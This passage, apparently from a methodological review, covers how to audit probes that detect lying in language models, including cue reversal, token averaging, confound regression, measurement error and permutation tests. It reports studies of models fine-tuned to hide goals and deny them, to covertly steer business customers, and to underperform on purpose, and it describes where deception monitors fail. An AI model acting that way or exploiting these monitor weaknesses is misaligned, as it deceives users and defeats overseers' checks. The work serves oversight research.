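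The auditor should vary deception while holding the cue fixed, to test whether the probe responds to deception, and then reverse their correlation, to test whether the probe follows the cue when the two conflict. The training data should also include both the usual and the reversed pairings, so that the probe can't rely on the cue without making mistakes.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their replacement probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in three equally weighted formats. In the first, the user asks for a fact and the researchers insert a true or a false statement. The second uses negated statements, such as that a city is not in Russia. In the third, the researchers use a system prompt to instruct the model always to answer "No" (or always "Yes") to a question where that answer is wrong. They insert both answers and label the correct one honest,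 although it disobeys the prompt and the model assigns it a probability below 1%.

The disobedient answers accounted for most of the change in the compliance score. After they were added on the same topics, the score of the chat version of the Marks/Bürger probe rose from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance data and from 0.885 to 0.975 under the character's prompt.

The new probe's perfect scores on the three reversed datasets are weak evidence for it, since the researchers designed its training data around the same cues. The characters are a better test because they do not appear in the training data, although the true answer still goes against the system prompt. The new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4 under the character's prompt. It did worst on characters from fictional worlds, scoring 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from Harry Potter.

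DolusChat came closest to the replacement among the earlier probes and slightly beat it on Gemma 3, with a score of 0.934. Its training pairs share the whole prompt and differ only in the answer. But its truthful answers also repeat what the system prompt says, so keeping the prompt the same does not separate truth from agreement with the prompt. This may explain its score of 0.032 on Llama's compliance data.

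An auditor can only reverse cues that someone has thought of. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored at least 0.990 on all three reversed datasets but only 0.171 under the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other cues probably remain to be found.

### Honest text that looks deceptive

An auditor can also use test examples that keep the cue but remove the deception. Gupta and colleagues tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes for Llama 3.3 70B this way, one trained on the instruction pairs and one on role-play. They wrote prompts that lead the model to produce false or deceptive-sounding text without trying to fool the user, and counted how often each probe flagged that text.

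| Test | What the model does | Flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Completes a fact with obvious irony | 87–100% by both probes |
| Wrong answers only | Plays a game in which false answers are the rule | 87–100% by both probes |
| Recital | Repeats a lying character's line as an actor | 87–100% by both probes |
| Medieval peasant | Answers from a peasant's beliefs | 96% by the role-play probe, 4% by the other |
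| Alien | Answers as a visitor from another planet | Below 36% by both probes |
| Paraphrase, translation | Rewords or translates a lying character's line | Below 36% by both probes |

The peasant and the alien are both characters with limited knowledge, but the role-play probe gave very different results for them. The content of their answers may be part of the reason. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the alien's answer, that Russia is the largest country, is true.

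The high rates show that these probes can't distinguish lying from performing a lie, but not which cue is responsible, because a sarcastic answer differs from a plain one in tone, truth and instructions at once. Gupta and colleagues also caution that other probes, training data or models may behave differently. The rates also depend on the threshold the researcher sets, so a probe that flags nearly every honest text of one kind might still give higher scores to lies of that kind. Comparing sarcastic lies with sarcastic truths under one prompt would test this.

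### Averaging over tokens brings in the format

Many probes score each token of a response and average the scores, so the result depends on everything in the response, including tags, stock phrases and reasoning unrelated to the lie.

Suppose an auditor trains a probe on free-form dialogue and tests it on multiple-choice answers wrapped in tags. The probe scores each token of a tag or stock phrase −1, ordinary prose 0 and, as intended, the token that states a false answer +5. A deceptive response of 40 tokens, 20 of them in tags or stock phrases, averages (−20 + 5) / 40 = −0.375. An honest response of the same length with 10 such tokens averages −10/40 = −0.25. The honest response has the higher average and so looks more deceptive, even though the probe detected the false answer.

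Reading only the answer token would give the right ranking here, but in other data it may miss a signal that is spread over an explanation. The last token of a response also carries information from earlier tokens, including the prompt, so reading a single position does not isolate the answer from its format.

A probe's performance can depend heavily on the token position it reads. When Von Klinski and colleagues moved the Marks/Bürger Truth probe from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn, its AUROC under the character's prompt rose from 0.607 to 0.898. On the compliance data it rose only from 0.070 to 0.164, so the better position did little to reduce the effect of that cue.

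Averaging may also have affected the stress tests. In the recital test, the response contains only the lying character's line. In the paraphrase example, the model also introduces its reworded line and explains that it has kept the meaning. Averaging over these sentences of ordinary assistant prose could lower the score. One could check this by scoring only the reworded line.

Before comparing honest and deceptive responses, the auditor should check whether they differ in length, layout or the position of the answer, and report which tokens the probe used in training and testing. Rewriting all responses into one template gives them the same format, but if the template drops the model's reasoning, it also removes content that the probe may legitimately have used.

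### The same denial, true from one model and false from another

Probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on others. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested six types of probe on four kinds of lie told by a Mistral model. In one kind, the model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. On that dataset, five of the six probe types scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at both layers tested, so they ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained on half of the same dataset scored 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half.

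The activations therefore differ between those lies and the honest answers, but not along the direction the other probes learned. This difference may still reflect some other cue in that dataset rather than honesty.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, responded with much more varied training data and more flexible probes. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, balanced between honest and deceptive and controlled for length and number of messages. To avoid philosophical uncertainty about intent, which deception usually involves, they label only "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. In the training data, the evidence for that belief is nearly always in the transcript or is common knowledge.

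Many of the transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. The first answer and the reply to this question can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, so neither the word nor the honesty of the first answer shows on its own whether the reply is a lie. In testing, the researchers often insert both "Yes" and "No" as alternative replies and subtract one score from the other, which removes whatever the conversation contributes equally to both.

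The best evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two such models both deny having a particular goal, but only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, and nothing in the text reveals which denial is the lie. A probe separated the two sets of transcripts with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

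This rules out wording as the explanation, but the denials come from two different networks. Zolfaghari's control copies showed that a probe can tell fine-tuned networks apart by differences unrelated to honesty. Such differences are a less likely explanation here because the probe was not trained to separate the two models. To produce this result, an accidental difference would have to lie along the probe's existing direction and have the correct sign.

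A second test keeps the network fixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of eight models about the goal it had and about goals it did not have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that conceal the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform in mathematics. The topic of the question differs between lies and honest denials in this test, whereas the matched denials keep the topic fixed but compare different networks. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the probes respond to something close to knowingly saying something false.

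The researchers chose relatively clear cases, keeping only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning also flagged and honest denials that it didn't. A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. After asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?", they compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and to denying a lie. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The result still supports the claim that the models carry the information, but a probe isn't needed to extract it.

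Their other tests are less well controlled. In one, a hint pushes a model towards an answer it does not otherwise give. Every lie therefore follows the hint, so a probe that detects hint-following would score as well as one that detects lying. Hints that agree with the model's own answer would separate lying from hint-following.

### When the definition of lying is in dispute

The scores in all of these experiments depend on what the researchers count as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count false answers given in character as lies, because a user sees the same false content whatever the reason for it. Gupta and colleagues label sarcastic answers and answers in the "wrong answers only" game as honest, because the model isn't trying to fool anyone. By von Klinski's definition, many answers Gupta's team reports as false alarms would be correctly detected lies.

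The definition of a sincere answer can turn a probe's failure into a success. If an answer counts as sincere when it agrees with the character the model is playing, and both answers are given under the character's prompt, every label flips and each AUROC becomes one minus its old value. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC on Gemma 4 then rises from 0.171 to 0.829. Its score of 1.000 on the persona-belief data is evidence against reading it as a detector of the character's beliefs, because there its output matched correct arithmetic rather than Nora's belief. But that prompt only describes a private belief and leaves the model free to contradict it, while the other prompts lead the model to speak as the character.

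An auditor should include answers on which definitions of deception disagree, such as jokes, fiction and sincere mistakes, to show which definition the probe's scores follow. The control set can't show which definition to use, so the auditor should state one before the test. A false answer given in character may matter if the purpose is to protect users from false information, but it may be irrelevant if the purpose is to find a model that is working against its users.

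If a lie is defined by what the model believes, we have to establish what it believes, which is difficult. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe detected the false denials to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997, but flagged only 2% of the same denials when the model made them to free users. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, which "believes" it has no hidden goal.

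They explain the low score of 0.63 for the mathematics model in a similar way, but they also looked for other evidence. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, and a separate method of interpreting activations also suggested that the model had not believed it had the goal. Evidence from outside the probe is essential here, because if an auditor may reclassify any missed lie as a sincere answer, no result can count against the probe.

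## Subtracting what a baseline already explains

Reversing a cue requires new examples, but an auditor may have only a fixed set, such as the 400 invented transcripts in which the deceptive ones are longer. A residual test tries to correct for such a difference by calculation, here using length as the baseline. There are several ways to do this, and each can produce a false positive or miss a real effect.

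The simplest measure is excess separability, the probe's accuracy minus the baseline's. Suppose the activations carry no information about length but contain a weak signal of deception, on which the two groups differ by one standard deviation. A probe would score about 0.69, while length alone scores 0.775, so the excess is about −0.08. If the two signals are independent within each group, a classifier that uses both scores about 0.816, so the activations add information to length, though an auditor could easily conclude from the negative excess that they add none.

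### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this mistake by giving the baseline to both classifiers:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

Here $B$ is the vector of baseline features, $h$ is the activation, and the semicolon joins two vectors into one. The zeros only fill the activation's place. In the example, the gain is 0.816 − 0.775 = 0.041. The activations no longer score lower for lacking information that the baseline already has.

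Hewitt and colleagues measure performance by the probe's loss, in bits, so that the gain estimates

$$I_V(h \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, h)$$

where $H_V$ is the lowest expected loss that any probe in a chosen family $V$, such as all linear probes, can reach from the given inputs. Unlike mutual information, this gain can grow when a layer makes the property easier to read. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that the gain Pimentel and colleagues defined is, in practice, plain subtraction.

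The two methods can lead to different conclusions about a network. Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's second contextual layer looked worse than the first at part-of-speech tagging partly because word identity is harder to extract from it. Conditional probing can test this by using the word's fixed vector as the baseline. The figures below show the information about each property, in bits.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
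|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the gap between the layers halves, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word alone supplies. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve contextual layers, plain subtraction shows part-of-speech information fading in the later layers, but under conditional probing, only the part already available from the word embedding fades. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods give similar results.

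The sentiment row also gives a rough idea of the estimation error. At layer 1, the conditional figure is 0.01 bits lower than the subtracted one, which in theory can't happen because a probe that receives both inputs can ignore the baseline.

The theory describes the best possible probe in the family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find it. Sample size matters to an auditor with 400 transcripts and 4,000 numbers per activation, because adding the activations may lower held-out accuracy through overfitting even if they contain something new. Adding them may also raise accuracy when they contain nothing new, if they hold the baseline's information in a form that is easier to learn.

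### Regressing a nuisance variable out of the activations

Instead of giving the baseline to the probe, an analyst can remove it from the activations first. Neuroscientists often do this when they train classifiers on brain scans, which they call decoding. They call nuisance variables confounds, and the method is confound regression. For each entry $j$ of the activation, the analyst fits a linear regression on the nuisance variables and keeps what is left:

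$$\hat\beta_j = (C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top X_j, \qquad X_j^{\mathrm{corr}} = X_j - C\hat\beta_j$$

$X_j$ holds the values of entry $j$ for all the items, and $C$ holds their nuisance variables plus a column of ones. If an entry rises by 0.002 per token on average, the analyst subtracts 0.002 times each transcript's length from that entry. The analyst then trains the probe on the corrected activations.

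*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) tested the method by predicting gender from the brain scans of 217 people. Men have larger brains on average, and brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where chance is 0.5. To find out whether the scans also contained more local differences, the researchers removed brain size from the data. When they did this using all 217 people at once and then cross-validated, the classifier often did significantly worse than chance. In simulations with no real signal, accuracy fell to 0% when there were 1,000 features and the confound matched the label perfectly.

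For example, suppose every deceptive transcript comes from one source and every honest one from another, and the analyst regresses out the source. Both groups then average exactly zero on every entry of the activation. If the analyst holds out 40 of the 200 deceptive transcripts and these average +0.4 on one entry, the remaining 160 must average −0.1, since the total is zero. The probe trains on these 160, so it learns to associate low values on this entry with deception, but the held-out deceptive transcripts have high values. The same reversal occurs on every entry where the held-out transcripts have a nonzero average, so thousands of small errors all push the prediction the wrong way.

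Estimating $\hat\beta_j$ from the training folds alone and applying it unchanged to the held-out fold fixes this. With this change, accuracy was at chance on simulated data without a signal. On the real scans, the score was lower than without correction but still well above chance. An auditor who regresses out length before splitting the data may therefore report that a real signal has disappeared.

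Snoek and colleagues also tested matching, in which they discarded people until brain size and gender were almost uncorrelated. This removed 46% of the sample for one type of scan, yet the classifier's scores often rose. The discarded people tended to be those the classifier got wrong. In a simulated case chosen to show the effect, matching raised the score from 0.589 to 0.801, and the classifier had misclassified 75% of the discarded items and 20% of the retained ones.

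Snoek and colleagues conclude that matching by discarding items is an inappropriate control, which seems too strong for an audit. Where their simulated data contained almost no signal, matching left accuracy at chance, so a clear result on matched transcripts can still show that a signal exists. But an auditor shouldn't trust the size of the score, because it may not hold for the transcripts that were left out.

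Removing a variable can also remove the property under test. If lying takes more words, deception causes part of the difference in length, so regressing out length discards some of what the auditor is looking for. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* warns that adjusting for many variables at once may remove the signal of interest completely. It adds that the data alone can't determine which variables are confounds, because this depends on the question. An auditor therefore needs a reason for including each variable in the baseline.

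### When the correction adds information about the label

Linear regression removes only linear effects. If an entry rises with length up to 400 tokens and then levels off, subtracting a straight line leaves a curved remainder that a nonlinear classifier can use. The correction can also add information to the features. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Confound-leakage*, using data on whether bank customers would take up a savings product. They used the label itself as the confound, which is the most extreme case, and estimated the correction from training data only. Removing the confound should have made prediction harder, but a small decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they shuffled every feature, destroying any real relation to the label, the AUROC was 0.52 without the correction and again 0.98 with it.

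This is easiest to see with a binary feature, such as whether a transcript contains a bulleted list. Suppose 30% of honest transcripts and 32% of deceptive ones contain a list. Subtracting each group's mean turns the honest values into −0.30 and 0.70, and the deceptive values into −0.32 and 0.68. A decision tree can then separate the groups perfectly by putting thresholds between these values, even though the original feature barely distinguished them.

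A linear probe is much less exposed to this, because the correction gives both groups the same mean in the training data. The risk is greater with more flexible probes. Random forests and small neural networks each scored higher on seven of ten standard datasets after the label was removed as a confound. Removing weaker simulated confounds, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 with the label, still raised scores on five of the ten. Skewed features are vulnerable as well as binary ones, so a nonlinear classifier trained on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, most of which are zero on most tokens, would need particular care.

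*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) describes the same danger and notes that it increases with the number of features. One check is to shuffle the features, apply the correction and see whether the classifier still beats chance, but this can miss a leak. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, a leak raised the explained variance from 0.29 to 0.42, while the shuffled features gave −0.01. The researchers did detect the leak when they predicted the target from only the part of the feature that the regression had removed. That part explained 0.51 of the variance, more than the original feature did.

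### Nuisance variables measured with error

These adjustments all also assume that the auditor has measured the nuisance variable accurately. Counting tokens is easy, but people or another model usually have to estimate topic, tone or the difficulty of a question. Adjusting for a noisy estimate removes only part of the variable's influence, and the remainder looks like an effect of the property under test.

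Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, adjusting for the ratings left a significant correlation 92% of the time.

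The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance came from the quantity of interest and the rest was error. Measurement error multiplies a variable's correlations by the square root of its reliability.

For an audit, suppose that difficulty has a correlation of 0.6 with the activation's score along some direction and 0.6 with the label, and that nothing else links the two. The activation and the label then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, all of it due to difficulty. The partial correlation, which adjusts for difficulty, is

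$$r_{AY \cdot N} = \frac{r_{AY} - r_{AN}\, r_{NY}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AN}^2)(1 - r_{NY}^2)}}$$

where $A$ is the activation's score, $Y$ the label and $N$ the nuisance variable. With a perfect measure of difficulty, the numerator is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0. If the measure has a reliability of 0.7, its correlations shrink to 0.6 × √0.7 = 0.502, and the result is

$$\frac{0.36 - 0.252}{1 - 0.252} = 0.144$$

With 400 items, a partial correlation of 0.144 has a t-statistic of about 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.004. The auditor would mistakenly report that the activations carry information about the label beyond difficulty.

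Collecting more data makes this worse. In this example, a test at the 5% level would be significant in about 30% of audits with 100 items, 83% of audits with 400, and practically all audits with 1,600, because larger samples give a more precise estimate of 0.144 when the true value is zero. Westfall and Yarkoni find the same pattern with weaker relationships. With correlations of 0.2, a reliability of 0.8 and 30,000 observations, the false positive rate is 25%.

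They also find that errors are most common at moderate reliability, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. This is partly because the measure of interest is also noisy in their analysis, so very low reliability hides every relationship. An auditor can compute an activation exactly, so, in a case like the one above, a worse measure of difficulty always leaves a larger false effect, up to the full 0.36.

Conditional probing has the same weakness. If the network represents difficulty more accurately than the auditor's estimate does, adding the activations improves the prediction even when the activations encode only difficulty. Even an exact token count is only a rough proxy if the network responds to the number of separate claims in a transcript.

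Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for the reliability of each measure. To estimate reliability, an auditor can have two people or two models rate the same items independently. If both raters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their ratings is the reliability of either one. The auditor can also calculate the reliability at which the whole effect would vanish. In the example, that value is 0.7, so the finding would stand only if the auditor could show that the difficulty measure was more reliable than that.

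### How the size of the baseline changes the result

Excess separability can produce false positives even when the auditor knows the right nuisance variable and measures it well, because a baseline's accuracy depends on how many features it has. Braun measured this with synthetic activations of 96 numbers at each of 12 layers. The suspect and reference items differed in a surface feature but not in memorisation, so every reported effect was false. The baseline received the same surface difference, spread over 96, 400 or 1,200 features. A sound test would report an effect about 5% of the time.

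| Features in the baseline | Accuracy of the baseline | False positives, largest excess at any layer | False positives, average excess | False positives, layer weights summing to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 0.609 | 0.530 | 0.640 | 0.000 |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

Adding features without adding items makes the direction that separates the two sets harder to estimate, so the baseline's held-out accuracy drops while the probe's stays the same. The excess therefore grows by about eight points from the first row to the last, even though the activations don't change.

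A permutation test doesn't correct for the probe learning a surface difference between the classes more easily than the baseline does. Shuffling the labels removes that difference, so both classifiers score close to 0.5 and the null distribution of the probe's excess over the baseline is centred near zero. The excess on the real labels can therefore be significant just because the probe is better at learning a surface difference that both classifiers could use.

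Adding features to a baseline can bias the test, which is easy to overlook because adding them seems cautious. The baseline Braun recommends includes short character sequences and has far more features than the activations have entries, so a test based on the probe's excess over that baseline would be biased towards finding contamination. A very simple baseline can create the opposite bias. A length rule has one feature to learn from 400 transcripts, while the probe may have 4,000 features, so the subtraction favours the baseline and may hide a real effect.

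### Layer weights that sum to zero

Braun's solution is to test how accuracy changes from layer to layer. The analyst gives each layer $\ell$ a weight $w_\ell$ and adds up the weighted excesses. The baseline's accuracy is the same number at every layer, so it comes out of the sum:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(\mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\mathrm{nuis}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\mathrm{nuis}} \sum_\ell w_\ell$$

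If the weights sum to zero, the last term is zero and the baseline doesn't affect the weighted sum. For example, three layers might have accuracies of 0.65, 0.66 and 0.70 and weights of −1, 0 and 1. The excesses are −0.002, 0.008 and 0.048 with the smallest baseline in the table, and 0.08, 0.09 and 0.13 with the largest. The weighted sum is 0.05 in both cases. With weights that sum to zero, false positives stay below 5% whatever the baseline's size, as the table's last column shows.

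The declared baseline no longer affects the test, so the embedding layer has to control for surface differences. Activations there reflect only which words a text contains. A network can recognise a memorised question only after its layers have combined the words, so memorisation should make later layers separate the sets better than the embedding does. Braun's weights increase with depth to detect this. But any signal that is equally strong at every layer cancels along with the baseline.

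### Why a flat depth profile is a bad assumption

A depth profile plots the probe's accuracy against the layer. Testing a rising profile against a slope of zero assumes that it would be flat without memorisation, meaning that surface differences are equally easy to decode at every layer. There is little reason to expect this, because a topic may be hard for a linear probe to decode from individual word vectors and much easier after several layers have combined them.

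Braun tested the assumption with two simulators. The simpler one treats layers as independent. When surface differences became 25% easier to decode towards the last layer, the test falsely reported memorisation 28.3% of the time, and when they became 50% easier, it did so 71.7% of the time. The other simulator imitates a residual stream in which the surface signal enters at the embedding and later layers add noise. In this simulator, accuracy without memorisation fell from 0.754 at the embedding to 0.657 at the last layer. The test gave no false positives, but it also had no power to detect memorisation, because any signal from memorisation first had to offset this decline.

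An auditor therefore has to estimate what the profile would look like without memorisation. Braun does this with a placebo comparison within the reference set, whose items the model has presumably never seen. The analyst splits these items into two groups that differ on the surface, for instance in length, and trains probes to tell the groups apart. Their accuracy at each layer gives a placebo profile, which the analyst subtracts:

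$$T_{\mathrm{adj}} = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,(\mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}^{\mathrm{plc}}_\ell)$$

Braun calls this recentring. If the placebo accuracies in the three-layer example were 0.65, 0.67 and 0.69, the placebo contrast would be 0.04, and subtracting it from the original 0.05 would leave 0.01.

The groups split from the reference set have to differ about as much as the suspect and reference sets do. With a random split, the groups would be alike and the probes would score near 0.5 at every layer. Braun tries splits of varying sharpness and keeps the one whose probe accuracy at the embedding layer is closest to the real comparison's, since that layer contains only surface information.

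Recentring lowered the false positive rate from 71.7% to 5.0% in the hardest case of the first simulator. In the second simulator, it restored the test's power, which reached 0.78 for a moderate effect. The corrected false positive rates ranged from 3.3% to 8.3%. Each figure comes from at most 60 simulated audits, so even 8.3% is compatible with the intended 5%.

### Equal samples and the splitting variable

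The placebo comparison needs as many items as the real one. Probes trained on fewer items are less accurate, and the drop in accuracy differs between layers, so a smaller placebo sample changes the shape of the accuracy profile across layers. An auditor with 200 suspect and 200 reference items could put only 100 on each side of the placebo split. In the first simulator, a half-size placebo gave false positives 21.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% at equal size. The second simulator showed no such difference.

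Braun requires a reference set twice the size of the suspect set, so that both comparisons can use the same number of items. An early run on a real model supports this. The probe used a shorter part of each question and half as many items, and the profile seemed to change from a hump to a decline. The change disappeared once the sample sizes were equal.

The splitting variable also matters. If the suspect and reference sets differ in topic but the analyst splits the reference set by length, the placebo profile describes the wrong difference. In simulations with progressively worse splitting variables, power fell from 0.825 to 0.450 while false positives stayed at or below 5%. Braun calls this failure benign because the test becomes less sensitive but not misleading.

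That may be too optimistic for real text. Splitting on a given variable can produce only a limited range of accuracies at the embedding layer, and the real comparison's accuracy may fall outside it. In one audit of PIQA questions, the closest placebo reached 0.497 at the embedding layer, while the real comparison reached 0.515. Braun acknowledges that such a gap biases the result in an unknown direction. Auditors should report the gap alongside the result and choose the splitting variable before seeing which one gives a significant result.

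### Depth profiles in real models

Braun also measured placebo profiles in two small Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. The table shows the range of each profile across layers and the effect of recentring on the test statistic. The blind classifier's accuracy indicates how much the two sets differ as text.

| Model and texts | Blind classifier | Range of placebo profile, in points | Statistic before | Placebo contrast | Statistic after |
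|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, GitHub | 0.490 | 3.9 | −0.0099 | 0.0116 | −0.0215 |
| 410M, GitHub | 0.494 | 3.1 | −0.0067 | 0.0048 | −0.0114 |
| 160M, Wikipedia | 0.517 | 2.9 | −0.0040 | 0.0066 | −0.0106 |
| 410M, Wikipedia | 0.521 | 2.7 | −0.0048 | 0.0050 | −0.0098 |
| 160M, WikiMIA | 0.856 | 29.1 | 0.0498 | 0.0138 | 0.0361 |
| 410M, WikiMIA | 0.855 | 12.6 | 0.0610 | 0.0153 | 0.0457 |

Accuracy varies across layers in every profile. On WikiMIA, it rises steeply to a peak in the middle layers and then falls, although none of the items in the placebo comparison should have been in the training data. An analyst who compared only the embedding with the middle layers could mistake this rise for memorisation. The range of accuracy across layers differs by more than a factor of two between the models on the same texts, so an auditor can't use a profile from another model. In the audits of PIQA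 questions, the range was wider when the probe used the full record than when it used only the question.

Braun reports a correlation of 0.87 between the blind classifier's accuracy and the range of the profile, and argues that the correction is largest where the texts differ most. The correlation comes from six audits that form two clusters, four with accuracy near 0.5 and two near 0.86, so it shows little more than that WikiMIA differs from the Pile. The amount subtracted follows the pattern much less closely. For the smaller model, it was 0.0138 on WikiMIA and 0.0116 on GitHub, even though the ranges were 29.1 and 3.9 points. This is probably because the profile is a hump, and weights that rise steadily with depth largely cancel its rise and fall.

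On the well-matched texts from the Pile, the correction is small in absolute terms but large relative to the statistic it corrects, and in three of the four audits it was larger than the uncorrected value. In such cases, the verdict can depend mainly on the placebo profile, which is itself an estimate and would change with a different split.

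## Computing significance when the control is itself an estimate

A placebo profile or a baseline's accuracy is estimated from a finite sample, so it would be different if the auditor collected the data again. A significance test has to allow for this error as well as the error in the probe's own score. Suppose a probe classifies 328 of the 400 invented transcripts correctly and the length rule classifies 310 correctly. The strength of the evidence that the probe is more accurate depends on how many transcripts only one of them gets right. If there are 50 such transcripts, the probe is right on 34 and the length rule on 16. If the two were equally accurate, the probe would do at least this well about 0.8% of the time. If there are 150, the split is 84 to 66, and the probability is about 8%.

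Both calculations treat the probe's predictions as fixed. But a different sample of transcripts would have produced a different probe, and the test has to account for that variation too.

### Refitting the probe after every shuffle

Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, describe two permutation tests for a classifier trained on half of the data and scored on the other half. The first test keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the test labels, to check whether that classifier does better than chance. The second shuffles all the labels and trains a new classifier each time, to check whether the data can be used to train a classifier that does better than chance. They prefer the second test because the null hypothesis is about the two groups, not about one classifier. They describe the difference between the tests as subtle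 and offer no formal analysis to support their preference.

The choice matters more with cross-validation, where every item helps to train the probes that score the other folds. With five folds, one unusual transcript can shift the predictions for four fifths of the data. An item bootstrap repeatedly draws items at random, with replacement, and recomputes the accuracy from the probes' existing predictions. Its spread therefore shows how much the score depends on which items the auditor tested, but not on which items trained the probes.

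In Braun's simulations without memorisation, both tests were meant to give a positive result 5% of the time. The test based on the item bootstrap did so between 3.0% and 8.7% of the time, depending on the setting, and the permutation test that refitted the probe did so between 2.0% and 2.5% of the time.

These rates are rough, because Braun reports running only 40 to 60 simulated audits per setting. In 60 audits, 8.7% is about five false positives and 2.5% is one or two. A test with a true rate of 5% would produce five or more false positives about 18% of the time, so the simulations cannot distinguish the recentred test's highest rate, 8.3%, from 5%. Braun would need about 400 audits per setting to distinguish them with a power of 0.8. This is feasible, since the whole study took about ten minutes on four processor cores.

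### Why ridge regression makes refitting cheap

A thorough audit may need thousands of shuffles at dozens of layers, with five folds each. Ridge regression avoids almost all of the refitting. It codes the labels as +1 and −1 and chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Its predictions are then a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels:

$$\hat{y} = Hy, \qquad H = X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

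$X$ holds the activations, one row per item, and $y$ holds the labels. Since $H$ depends only on the activations, the analyst computes it once and multiplies it by each new set of shuffled labels.

These predictions are for items that the model trained on. Treder (2018), in *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces*, uses a formula that converts their errors into held-out errors without training another model:

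$$\dot{e}_{\mathrm{Te}} = (I - H_{\mathrm{Te}})^{-1}\,\hat{e}_{\mathrm{Te}}$$

Here $\hat{e}_{\mathrm{Te}}$ is the error on a test fold when the model has trained on all the data, $\dot{e}_{\mathrm{Te}}$ is the error when it has not trained on that fold, and $H_{\mathrm{Te}}$ is the part of $H$ for that fold. If the fold is a single item with $H_{\mathrm{Te}} = 0.8$ and $\hat{e}_{\mathrm{Te}} = 0.1$, its held-out error is 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. Treder found this calculation up to 10,000 times faster than retraining, depending on the number of features and items.

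Braun builds a similar matrix, with zeros wherever two items share a fold. With 1,000 items in each set and 2,048 numbers per activation, the matrix took 6.5 seconds to build and 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds. Refitting the probe for every shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours. This shortcut does not work for logistic regression, because its predictions are not a fixed matrix times the labels.

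The matrix must not depend on the real labels in any other way. If the auditor tunes $\lambda$ to the real labels and reuses it for the shuffled ones, the comparison is biased toward the real score. To avoid this, the auditor can fix $\lambda$ in advance, or build a matrix for each candidate value and choose $\lambda$ again after every shuffle.

According to *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016), neuroimaging researchers usually assign items to new folds after every shuffle, but this would require a new matrix each time. If the auditor has balanced the two groups within each fold, shuffling labels only within folds keeps the groups balanced and the matrix unchanged.

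### The number of shuffles limits the p-value

If there is no effect, the real score is equally likely to take any rank when it is ranked with the $B$ shuffled scores. It is therefore the highest with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 shuffles this is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result is significant at the 5% level only if the real score is higher than every shuffled score.

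Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show what happens when researchers calculate p by dividing the number of shuffles that match or beat the real score by $B$, the total number of shuffles. With 20 shuffles, p is 0 if no shuffle does so and 1/20 = 0.05 if one does, and both count as significant. The false positive rate is then 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended 5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the correct formula, which adds one to both the count and $B$ before dividing.

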